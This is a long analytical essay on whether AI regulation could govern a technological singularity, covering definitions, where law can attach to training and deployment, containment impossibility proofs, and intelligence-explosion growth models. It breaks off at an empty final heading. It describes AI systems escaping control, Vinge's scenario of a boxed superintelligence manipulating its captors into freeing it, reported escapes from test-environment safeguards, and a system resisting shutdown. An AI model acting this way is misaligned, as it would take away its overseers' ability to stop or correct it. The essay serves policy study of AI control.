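# Whether regulating the deployment of AI can govern a technological singularity once it has begun

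## What a singularity is and what it means to regulate deployment

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances too fast for humans to predict or control. Most writers on the subject expect artificial intelligence to bring it about, because a system good enough at AI research could help build a better system, which could help build a better one still. Governments have started to regulate AI much as they regulate other products, by putting duties on the companies that sell it and the organisations that use it. People disagree about whether such rules could do anything about a singularity once it had begun. Some think they could not, because a singularity is by definition beyond human control. Others think lawmakers can still affect whether the process starts, how fast it runs and under what conditions.

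Governing a singularity was for decades a question for science fiction writers and a few mathematicians, but it has become a practical one because AI systems now do part of the work of building AI. In September 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* by Alan Chan, Christoph Winter, Andrew Barto and colleagues. The paper urges policymakers, including heads of government, to prepare for an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the warning comes partly from inside the companies whose research it concerns. It cites Anthropic's August 2026 figure that AI systems complete 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level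 supervision. A few technology executives have gone further and said that the singularity has already begun, though whether they are right depends heavily on how they define it.

### Four definitions, 1958 to 2005

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is second-hand. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam mentioned neither intelligent machines nor control in his one-sentence account.

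In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

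Writers who quote the passage often drop that condition, as Gizmodo has pointed out. The omission changes the meaning, because the condition leaves open whether people would keep control during an explosion. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not advocating delay. He declined to guess what principles the machines designed by ultraintelligent ones would work on.

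Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded" and, from the human point of view, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", so people could neither predict nor control what followed. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2005) put the idea more mildly, writing that nothing need become infinite and that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which allows that people could still know something about it.

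Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, took the word back towards von Neumann. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he described a future period in which technological change is so fast, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He has in mind the steep part of an exponential curve. Growth rates stay finite, and people keep up by merging with their machines; only to "unenhanced" humans does history seem to break. Loss of control is no part of this. "We will gain power over our fates," Kurzweil wrote, and he added that humanity was already in the early stages of the transition. (He also reprints Good's passage, and stops just before the condition about docility.)

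### Speed, prediction and control

These definitions contain three separate claims: that change accelerates, that it passes beyond prediction, and that it passes beyond control. Von Neumann and Kurzweil mainly assert the acceleration. Vinge's discarded models are about prediction, but he also describes a loss of control. The computing pioneer Alan Turing did so earlier, writing in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). Loss of control has since become a common popular meaning of "singularity". Mucci's explainer for IBM, *What is the technological singularity?* (2024), defines it as a scenario in which technological growth becomes "uncontrollable and irreversible".

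In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2016) takes Good's recursive mechanism as the core sense of "singularity", between a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable consequences) and a strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity). If the first generation of machines took two years to design and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, though physical limits would presumably intervene well before that. An ordinary exponential curve of the kind Kurzweil draws, by contrast, never reaches infinity.

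The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people mix up such claims. He distinguished three schools: accelerating change, Vinge's "event horizon" beyond which nobody can predict, and the intelligence explosion. He argued that the modest versions support one another but the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast 2099 assumes both that such minds are predictable and that they will not speed up technological progress.

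His strong version of the explosion also has a threshold. Each improvement in intelligence must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each triggers 0.9 on average, the chain dies out after an average of ten improvements, including the first, whereas at 1.1 it keeps growing until it reaches some outside limit.

Loss of control, which is not one of Yudkowsky's schools, can also be true or false independently of the other claims. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second, but nobody can stop it. As Yudkowsky observes, a person would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. A technician who couldn't predict its moves could still have unplugged it.

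These differences matter to lawmakers. Speed is a problem for institutions that deliberate slowly, but less of a problem for a rule already in force. Unpredictability defeats a rule that must name the harm in advance, but it weakens a rule much less if the rule names an activity, such as training a model above a certain size. Loss of control is worse than either, because it removes the means of enforcement. A process could be fast and unpredictable for a long time before people lost control of it.

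### Where a rule can attach

Regulating deployment sounds like a single act, but a model goes through several stages, and "deployment" can refer to more than one of them.

A developer first trains a model by processing large amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, need large data centres for this. A state can therefore set rules for the chips or the size of a training run, or require developers to get permission before starting one.

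The developer may then use the model in-house, sometimes long before any customer does. This is called internal deployment. Staff use the model to write software, and copies of it can run experiments whose results are used to build the next model. Several measures that GovAI recommends apply at this stage: auditors inside the company, reports on how much of the research AI systems are doing, isolated networks for that research, and an option to shut down high-stakes experiments.

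Most people take "deployment" to mean external release, in which a company offers the model as a product or publishes the file for anyone to download and run. A state can demand safety tests, documentation or limits on access for either kind of release. Timing matters a lot for a published file, because the developer cannot recall copies on other people's machines.

After a model is released, hospitals, banks and private individuals use it. A rule at this stage binds the user, and might forbid certain uses or require a doctor to check what the system recommends.

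Most products cause harm after they reach customers, so it makes sense to concentrate the rules on sale and use. But an intelligence explosion could happen inside a company, which could train a model, use it to build its successor, and repeat the process many times without selling anything. If a law's duties begin only at external release, they would not apply to any of this work, however heavy the penalties. Whether a law can govern an intelligence explosion therefore depends largely on which stage it covers.

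Rules also differ in when they apply. A driving test applies before any harm is done, since nobody may drive alone until they have passed it. Damages apply afterwards, when a driver who hits a cyclist has to pay for the injury. People who expect to pay damages also tend to take more care. But damages require a working court, a driver whom the court can identify and a loss that money can make good. A test requires none of these, though the examiner has to know beforehand what to look for, and the police have to catch people who drive without a licence. For AI, a licence to begin a training run would work like the driving test, and a fine for concealing a dangerous result would work like damages.

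### The start and the point of no return

In this report, a singularity starts when AI progress begins to accelerate mainly because AI is doing the research. The point of no return is the moment after which no human institution could stop or redirect the process. Defining the singularity as uncontrollable merges the two, but the point of no return could come well after the start, or never. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark Turing made in 1951, about machines that think more intelligently than people do but that people might still keep in a subservient position "by turning off the power at strategic moments". In that scenario, machines have already surpassed human intelligence, but the point of no return has not arrived. GovAI likewise defines an intelligence explosion only by its speed, and lists irreversible escape from human control as one of its risks.

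How long the gap lasts depends on how quickly people can respond as well as on how quickly the process moves. Kurzweil tells a parable about a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the water and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, the pads cover the whole lake and his fish are dead. Suppose the pads double every three days and clearing equipment takes nine days to arrive. Nine days is three doublings, so the owner has to order the equipment before the pads cover an eighth of the lake, when most of the water is still clear. If he already has the equipment, he can wait until the lake is almost covered. Similarly, a government that already has inspectors, legal powers and a tested way to shut down a data centre faces a later point of no return than one that must first draft a bill.

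The growth rate could vary enormously. Vinge contrasted a soft takeoff, which takes years and might leave people still arguing about when it began and ended, with a hard takeoff, which gives no obvious warning and is over in perhaps less than 100 hours. He thought people with better tools for thinking might keep up with a soft takeoff well enough to exercise some control. A hard takeoff would reach the point of no return almost as soon as it started, so only arrangements made beforehand would help much. The speed also depends on what drives the acceleration. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares feedback through software, which is delayed by the time it takes to train a new model, with feedback through chip production, which requires building new factories. An explosion that depended on new factories would presumably leave regulators more time.

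Neither the start of a singularity nor the point of no return is necessarily obvious when it happens. Vinge suspected that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers involved, who would think they were just adjusting some parameters. The point of no return may be even harder to recognise, because the clearest evidence of having passed it is a failed attempt to stop. A law meant to take effect at the start therefore needs a measurable proxy for it. One candidate is the share of AI research that AI systems carry out.

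It also matters whether institutions are unable to stop the process or just unwilling. Vinge believed that work towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings a competitive advantage and a prohibition only ensures that somebody else gets there first. This argument is about rivalry between humans, and it applies before a singularity begins, while humans are still fully in control. Vinge did not think this rivalry left them helpless. "We are the initiators," he wrote in the same essay, and he thought humans had the freedom to set the initial conditions, though he warned that, as with an avalanche, it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

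## The argument that a singularity is beyond the law by definition

Anyone who defines a singularity as uncontrollable has a short argument that no law could govern one:

1. A singularity is beyond human control.
2. Law works only through people or organisations that are able to comply with it.
3. So no law can reverse a singularity.

Most people who make this argument do not spell out its steps. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives some examples in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). One writer he quotes describes superhuman intelligences as "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints created by human designers". Another argues that superintelligences are by definition smarter than people, who could not understand them and "therefore could not control them". An essay in The Regulatory Review applies the same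 idea to product safety. Its author writes that a recall "may be beside the point" once somebody has achieved the singularity.

The argument is partly right, because a court order to shut down a system works only if someone can do it. A court can fine a company for failing to shut the system down, but the fine does not give the company the means to comply.

### What a definition can settle

If somebody defines an "unstoppable fire" as one that no fire brigade can put out, it follows that no brigade can put out an unstoppable fire. But whether a particular fire is unstoppable depends on the wind, the dry grass and the number of fire engines, not on the definition. Similarly, a person who calls a period of very fast AI progress a singularity still has to show that people could not stop it. The relevant evidence would be about who supplies the electricity, where the copies of the model are,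 and what the system does when its operators try to switch it off.

Law works through people who can comply, and the developer's staff are only some of them. Automated AI research also depends on the people who own the buildings, sell the power and make the chips, and a law can bind all of them. Law can no longer govern the system only when the system doesn't need anyone a court can reach, or can deceive or defeat them all. That may happen one day, but it will be because of what the system can do, not because of how "singularity" is defined.

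The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because a law can influence a process it cannot reverse. Building codes cannot stop an earthquake, but they affect how many houses fall down because builders have to follow them years before it happens.

Even if people could not understand a superintelligence, the further claim that they could not control it needs defending. People can stop a machine whose moves they cannot predict, as a technician could have unplugged Deep Blue. Deep Blue did not look for ways to keep running, though, and a superintelligence might. That is a much better reason to doubt human control than unpredictability alone, but it depends on the abilities and aims of a particular system, so it needs evidence.

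The argument also ignores the time between the start of a singularity and the point of no return, when people could still stop the process. It shows only that a law that first takes effect after that point would be too late to stop it. The essay in The Regulatory Review sensibly concludes that action should come earlier. Its author suggests that companies should have to complete a review before taking critical steps, modelled on the review of clinical trials for new drugs, and asks whether an agency should have the power to check that they do so. The author also finds it odd that, when the essay appeared, many rules covered biological experiments that might accidentally produce a "smart" laboratory animal, but none covered engineering that might lead to a singularity.

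### The inevitability argument

Vinge's claim that a ban only lets somebody else get there first is a different argument, although people often confuse the two. It rests on human rivalry rather than on a definition, so rivalry could defeat a ban even while every AI system in the world still obeyed its operators. Conversely, governments might find it easy to agree never to start a process they could not later stop.

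Vinge claimed only that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He allowed that it might not happen. In that case he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The result would be very powerful machines that never "wake up". So even Vinge left open whether any real process would fit his definition.

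He also doubted that safeguards would help. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had argued that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. If a captor spent one minute reading a message, the prisoner would have almost two years to prepare the next. Sooner or later, Vinge thought, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge expected rules built into the machine itself to fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted machine, and competition would favour the dangerous version.

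The prisoner's speed helps him only if his captors choose to keep reading his messages and acting on them. A law could limit how they use his advice or require them to wait before using it. The point about competition is harder to answer, but it is as much a reason for common rules as for giving up on rules, since no developer loses ground by accepting a restriction that also binds its rivals. It is difficult, however, to bind all the rivals, including those in other countries.

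The inevitability argument also implies that lawmakers have more influence than it first suggests. If a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first", it changes who builds the machine, and so presumably what safeguards it has and what its builders want from it. These are among the initial conditions that Vinge thought people were free to set, so that things might happen in ways "less inimical than others". This influence could make things worse, because a country that stops its most careful developers may allow careless ones to take the lead.

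The libertarian columnist Thomas L. Knapp combined the two arguments in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was calling for a "global licensing and regulatory framework" for AI. In *Regulatory Capture Won't Stop the Singularity*, published by The Garrison Center, Knapp argued that regulation would not keep AI from reaching a singularity: "If that's going to happen, it's going to happen no matter what we do." He expected some governments to ignore a global framework openly and others to evade it secretly, and he argued that those governments would get more of the benefits of AI, sooner. He thought regulation would do well only at protecting companies like OpenAI from competition, because the regulators would be experts who had come from jobs in the industry or would soon take them.

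Knapp's sentence about what is going to happen resembles what ancient philosophers called the idle argument, which says that if you are going to recover from your illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. But calling the doctor may be the reason you recover. Knapp appeals to history to show that nothing people do makes a difference. Our ancestors started using tools at least 3.3 million years ago, and he thinks that once people had tools that could crack nuts and travel better than they could, it was inevitable that they would build one that could think better. Even if he is right that this was inevitable, a trend over millions of years doesn't show whether the last step will take ten years or fifty, or who will take it. His complaint about OpenAI also assumes that regulation would keep newcomers out, in which case it would affect who builds the most advanced AI.

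Knapp was puzzled that J. Mauricio Gaona had written in *The Hill* that the AI singularity was "already underway" and yet recommended regulation. Gaona placed the "point of no return" at a further advance in learning algorithms, which he said had not yet happened. His recommendation made sense if the process had begun but had not reached that point.

### Executives who say it has begun

By 2026, leaders of AI companies were announcing the singularity. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on a podcast released on 25 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He expected it to be "hugely positive". Elon Musk had made a similar declaration in January, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin thought humanity was approaching it. On 17 October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in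 a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok that the evidence that the singularity "has now begun" had become convincing that year. "The singularity is here," he added, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

If singularities are by definition beyond control and this one has begun, then AI is already beyond control, but Clark disagreed. TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"* reports that he believed AI was still under human control, despite several well-publicised incidents in which systems had got past the safeguards of test environments. He thought only a few years were left to introduce suitable protections. At a panel the day before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026), he had said that people could get AI under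 control if they took it seriously, but that companies must not be the only ones making the decisions.

Clark contradicts himself only if "singularity" means a loss of control, and that meaning comes mostly from the journalists. A Reuters story, which the Azerbaijani news agency Report carried as *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), explains a singularity as AI development outpacing human control. In the passages that Asianet Newsable quotes and summarises, Clark describes a feedback loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and the improved infrastructure makes more capable AI possible. Altman's meaning is similar. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) traces his remark to his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which argued that humanity had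 already passed the "event horizon" and that the change would come gradually, as AI took on more research and coding. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing returns, so Altman's metaphor suggests that the change is irreversible, but an irreversible change can still be controlled. Governments regulate electricity in great detail, though nobody could now undo its invention.

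The implications of the executives' claims therefore depend on the definition of a singularity. If it is a period of very rapid change, as Kurzweil defines it, they may well be right, and lawmakers need to work faster. If it is the process Good described, in which machines design better machines, they are only partly right. Khaleej Times reports that several researchers think current models still depend on objectives, computing infrastructure and training methods that humans create. A law can regulate the people who create each of these.

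If a singularity is a barrier to prediction, Clark's own lecture is evidence that it hasn't arrived. He presented a model by Anthropic's economists in which US output rises from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. The scenario is extreme, and Clark admitted that it "sounds very outlandish", but nobody would try to put a figure on a future they considered unknowable. Finally, if a singularity is a loss of control, Clark evidently thinks it hasn't happened, since his call for "unusual and serious rules" would be pointless if it had.

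None of this is strong evidence that a singularity of any kind has begun. Both men have a large financial stake in people believing that their products are hugely important. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly in November, and IBTimes UK notes that critics accused Altman of selling both hype and fear.

### A proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence

A mathematical proof would be much better support than a definition. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) claims to offer one, building on a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

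Some computer programs eventually stop, while others run forever. Turing proved that no checker can correctly report, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. This question of whether a program will stop is known as the halting problem, and computer scientists call it "undecidable" because no procedure can answer it correctly with a yes or no in every case.

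Alfonseca and colleagues want to know whether a similar checker could identify dangerous AI. They imagine a function *Harm(R, D)*, which reports whether a program *R* would harm humans if it ran on the input *D*, where *D* may be as complex as the state of the whole world. A second function, *Control(R, D)*, blocks the program if *Harm* reports danger and lets it run otherwise. The proof that *Harm* cannot exist goes as follows:

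1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, which first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the outside world. If *T* ever finishes, *HaltHarm* then carries out some action that harms people.
2. *HaltHarm* therefore harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
3. Suppose that *Harm* gives the right answer for every program, and apply it to *HaltHarm*. If the answer is yes, *T* stops. If the answer is no, *T* runs forever.
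4. *Harm* would thus solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so *Harm* is impossible.

Since *Control* relies on *Harm*, it is impossible too. To extend the result from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that at least one of the operations available to it is harmful. Judging whether it is safe would then involve judging arbitrary programs, which nobody can do without error.

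The theorem is much narrower than the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which Germany's Max Planck Society used to announce it. Two of the researchers worked at one of the society's institutes. The paper calls a machine "containable" only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Locking every AI in a vault and never letting it do anything would prevent the harm but would not count as containment. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss this option, in the form of a metal cage that blocks all signals, and object that people would lose the enormous benefits of the AI.

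The claim also became more cautious. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called containment impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, they call "total containment" impossible in principle and add that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero.

### Particular programs and cautious regulators

The most common reply is that the theorem covers all possible programs, whereas people only need to judge the ones they plan to run. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. CSER adds that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Even Yampolskiy, who thinks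 advanced AI is uncontrollable, noted in the preprint *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues had proved their result "only for arbitrary programs".

The paper's example of the "busy beaver" supports this reply but also shows its limits. Among very simple computing machines of a given size, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols on a blank tape and then stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, although each size has an answer. In 1989 two programmers found a machine with five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before stopping. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that no five-state machine that eventually stops runs longer. So people can settle a particular case of an undecidable problem, but this one took 35 years, and a five-state machine is vastly simpler than a modern AI model.

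Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. Engineers verify some software mathematically, for instance in train scheduling, but only by restricting what the programs and their inputs can be. A superintelligence restricted like this, they argue, would be no use against epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER disagrees, because the problems people care about are not arbitrary and an AI could tackle them without running arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people do not choose programs at random. CSER concedes, however, that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and regards this as a great potential source of risk. The remaining disagreement is about how well engineers can understand very complicated systems, which Turing's result does not settle.

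A regulator also has the option of blocking harmless programs, whereas *Control* has to let every one of them run. Aviation authorities ground uncertified aircraft without working out whether they would have crashed. A law could similarly forbid developers to run any AI system above a certain size until they had proved that it was safe. The developer would have to find the proof, and the regulator would only have to check it, which is routine if the proof is fully formal. Such a law would block many harmless systems, but the theorem does not exclude it.

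Such a rule would be pointless if no useful system could ever pass. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that some could. They accept that no general method can decide whether any given AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. But engineers who start with components proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment, can build an unlimited number of systems with the same guarantee. In one design in the paper, a "judge" program inspects each of the model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one.

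The design works only if the model is certain to produce an output, and Melo and colleagues show that this guarantee is easily lost. An AI agent is typically a model that a surrounding program runs repeatedly, so it might run forever without producing a final result to judge. They propose a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. Lawmakers could similarly issue permits for a limited amount of running time, after which inspectors would look again.

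There are two large obstacles. The first is that the judge program needs an exact definition of acceptable behaviour, which Melo and colleagues name as the main practical difficulty. The second is the amount of checking. Real computers have finite memories, so in theory somebody could test a model on every possible input, but an input of *L* bits can take 2^*L* forms. With 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of ordinary text, there are around 10^90 forms, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows how to give a complete safety proof for today's largest models. A regulator that insisted on one would in effect ban those models, while a regulator that accepted ordinary tests might let some dangerous systems pass.

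Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that people might not notice when a superintelligence had arrived. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about what programs compute for every program, and they take this to include the question of whether a program is superintelligent. This would be a problem for a law that applied only to "superintelligent" systems. A law could instead take effect at a set number of chips in a data centre or a set amount of electricity used in a training run, since Rice's theorem does not cover these quantities and inspectors can measure them.

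### What "fully" leaves open

Yampolskiy's case is wider than a single theorem. He reviews arguments from several fields and concludes that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". He puts much of the burden of proof on the other side, since nobody has shown rigorously that control is possible. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and leaves easier ones aside. (A program that plays noughts and crosses, he agrees, is fully controllable.)

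One of Yampolskiy's arguments distinguishes four kinds of control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" A car under explicit control stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. A car under implicit control pulls over at the first safe place. A car under aligned control works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. A car under delegated control doesn't wait for an order, and may take the passenger to the gym because the exercise would do him good. With each step the car gets better at avoiding the consequences of a foolish order, but the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control or hand it to a benevolent machine, but that neither choice gives them both control and safety.

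Anyone who wants a machine to run the world well faces this dilemma. Lawmakers usually want only to be able to stop an AI system or keep it out of certain activities, and they do not need its help in deciding what is good for people. Explicit control would often be enough for these purposes, provided that the system obeyed.

Yampolskiy also quotes a purported proof that nobody can solve the control problem for the whole world. In it, someone removes the safeguards from an AI that has been proved safe, then distributes the altered program so widely that nobody can recall it. The conclusion is plausible, but a person has to alter the program and publish it, and a law could forbid both acts. Such a law would not prevent every violation, but it could make violations rarer, and it could require developers to guard the original program more closely.

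No law fully controls what it regulates. Yuan (2021), writing for the technology site Synced, quotes Alfonseca himself asking whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It is not, but laws against murder still greatly reduce the number of murders. Yampolskiy would answer that the comparison fails when a single mistake could kill everyone. He accepts that some kinds of control may be possible in some situations and that people can hope for "safer AI", but writes that for threats to human existence "there is no such thing as partial safety".

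Partial control can be very useful while AI development is slow but of little use once it is fast. Suppose a regulator's tests let through one dangerous system for every million that developers submit. At a hundred submissions a year, the first mistake would come after ten thousand years on average. If automated research raised the number to a million a year, the first mistake would come after one year on average. This is a reason to limit the speed of development as well as to improve the tests.

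Complete pessimism about control would not make law pointless either. Yampolskiy quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who does not share his pessimism. Christiano thinks that even discovering that AI cannot be controlled could help, because people would be more likely to agree not to build dangerous systems. Such an agreement would have to take effect while people could still decide whether to build them.

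## How much time would be left once AI research runs itself

People could redirect an intelligence explosion only before the point of no return. Nobody can say when a future AI system would escape human control, but several researchers have estimated how quickly AI would improve once it did its own research. Their estimates give a rough idea of how far the technology could advance while a parliament debated a bill.

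### Doublings that shorten or lengthen

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the feedback with a toy model. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers, which write two papers a month between them.

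Ideas get harder to find, so the second doubling needs more papers than the first. Suppose it needs three instead of two. Two researchers can write three papers in a month and a half, so the second doubling is still quicker than the first, which took two months. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each takes 75% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If every doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows down although there are more and more researchers. Progress keeps a steady pace only if the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, because the number of researchers doubles too.

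Economists use a more general version, which goes back to a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. Let *S* be the level of software, meaning how much AI labour a given set of chips can supply. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the derivation, which has three steps:

1. The growth rate of *S* is proportional to *L*^λ × *S*^(−β), where *L* is the amount of research labour. The number λ is the return to research effort. It equals 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and it is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The number β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves.
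2. When AI supplies the labour and the number of chips is fixed, *L* is proportional to *S*, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.
3. The growth rate of *S* is therefore proportional to *S*^(λ−β).

Forethought combines λ and β into a ratio, *r* = λ/β. If *r* is above 1, software grows faster the better it gets, so each doubling takes less time than the last, while below 1 each doubling takes longer.

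Suppose the first doubling takes six months, which is about how long Forethought thought software took to double in efficiency in 2025, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. (This corresponds to an *r* of about 1.5 if λ is 1.)

| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time | Software compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 2 times |
| 2nd | 4.8 months | 10.8 months | 4 times |
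| 3rd | 3.8 months | 14.6 months | 8 times |
| 4th | 3.1 months | 17.7 months | 16 times |
| 10th | 0.8 months | 26.8 months | about 1,000 times |
| 20th | less than 3 days | 29.7 months | about 1 million times |

The total never passes 30 months, however many doublings there are. The European Union's AI Act took about 39 months from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force. If legislators began work on a similar law when AI took over the research, the formula would reach infinity nine months before the law entered into force. Even a legislature that worked twice as fast would not finish until the fifth doubling.

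A starting point of six months may be too long. Forethought expects the first systems that can fully automate AI research to do as much work as millions of top human researchers, and it roughly estimates a doubling time of a month or two at that stage. If the first doubling took one month, the first four would take less than three months and the infinite series would take five. But Forethought acknowledges that early systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would initially do only as much work as a few thousand people.

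Lawmakers would have more time if progress slowed, but software could still improve a great deal before they passed a law. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. If the first took six months, software would improve almost sixteenfold during the 39 months. A law passed at the end of that period could still be enforceable, but its drafters would have written it for much weaker AI.

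### The time between generations

Nobody expects software to become infinitely good. The formula gives that result partly because it assumes that every improvement speeds up research at once, but a developer has to finish a new model before the model can do any research.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published in August 2026, uses "generation time" to mean the time taken by one cycle of a feedback loop. For example, when a microphone picks up sound from a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to reach the microphone. The steps in AI development are much longer. In its comparison of three types of explosion, Forethought estimated that training a new leading model took about three months.

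The paper proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if it eventually exceeds every limit and the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Generations that each take half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's example, shrink fast enough. Generations that take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so capability does not become infinite by any finite date, however much each generation improves on the last. If the generation time shrinks fast enough, even a small fixed improvement per generation is sufficient.

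According to the paper, generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same. Better methods for the main training run take months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades.

A minimum generation time greatly slows the growth in the table's example. If each doubling requires a new model and no model takes less than three months, the first four doublings happen as before and every later one takes three months. After 30 months software is 256 times as good as at the start, instead of infinitely good, and after 39 months it is about 2,000 times as good. Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude before it reached physical limits, which it considers equivalent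 to roughly four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Thirteen orders of magnitude is about 43 doublings, which would take just under 30 months without the minimum and about eleven years with it, long enough for the EU to pass three laws one after another at the speed of the AI Act.

A legally required waiting period between models could set a minimum generation time. Growth could still be very fast, because this would not set a minimum doubling time. One new model might be twice as good as its predecessor and the next a hundred times as good. The paper shows that growth can be faster than any exponential even when every generation takes equally long.

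Progress does not have to accelerate to be dangerous. If automated research made AI progress steadily ten times as fast, a year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and 39 months would bring more than 32 years. A bill that took 39 months to come into force would be like one whose drafting began in early 1994, when most people had never used the web, and that came into force in 2026.

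Forethought's earlier report is less confident that training time would slow progress. If AI researchers made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut the training run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a larger model. Companies would also choose shorter runs if a model was likely to be out of date within weeks. Forethought therefore expects retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Both papers could be right about the next few generations, since training could become much faster before it reached a minimum. They disagree mainly about how long training runs could keep getting shorter.

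### How good the estimates are

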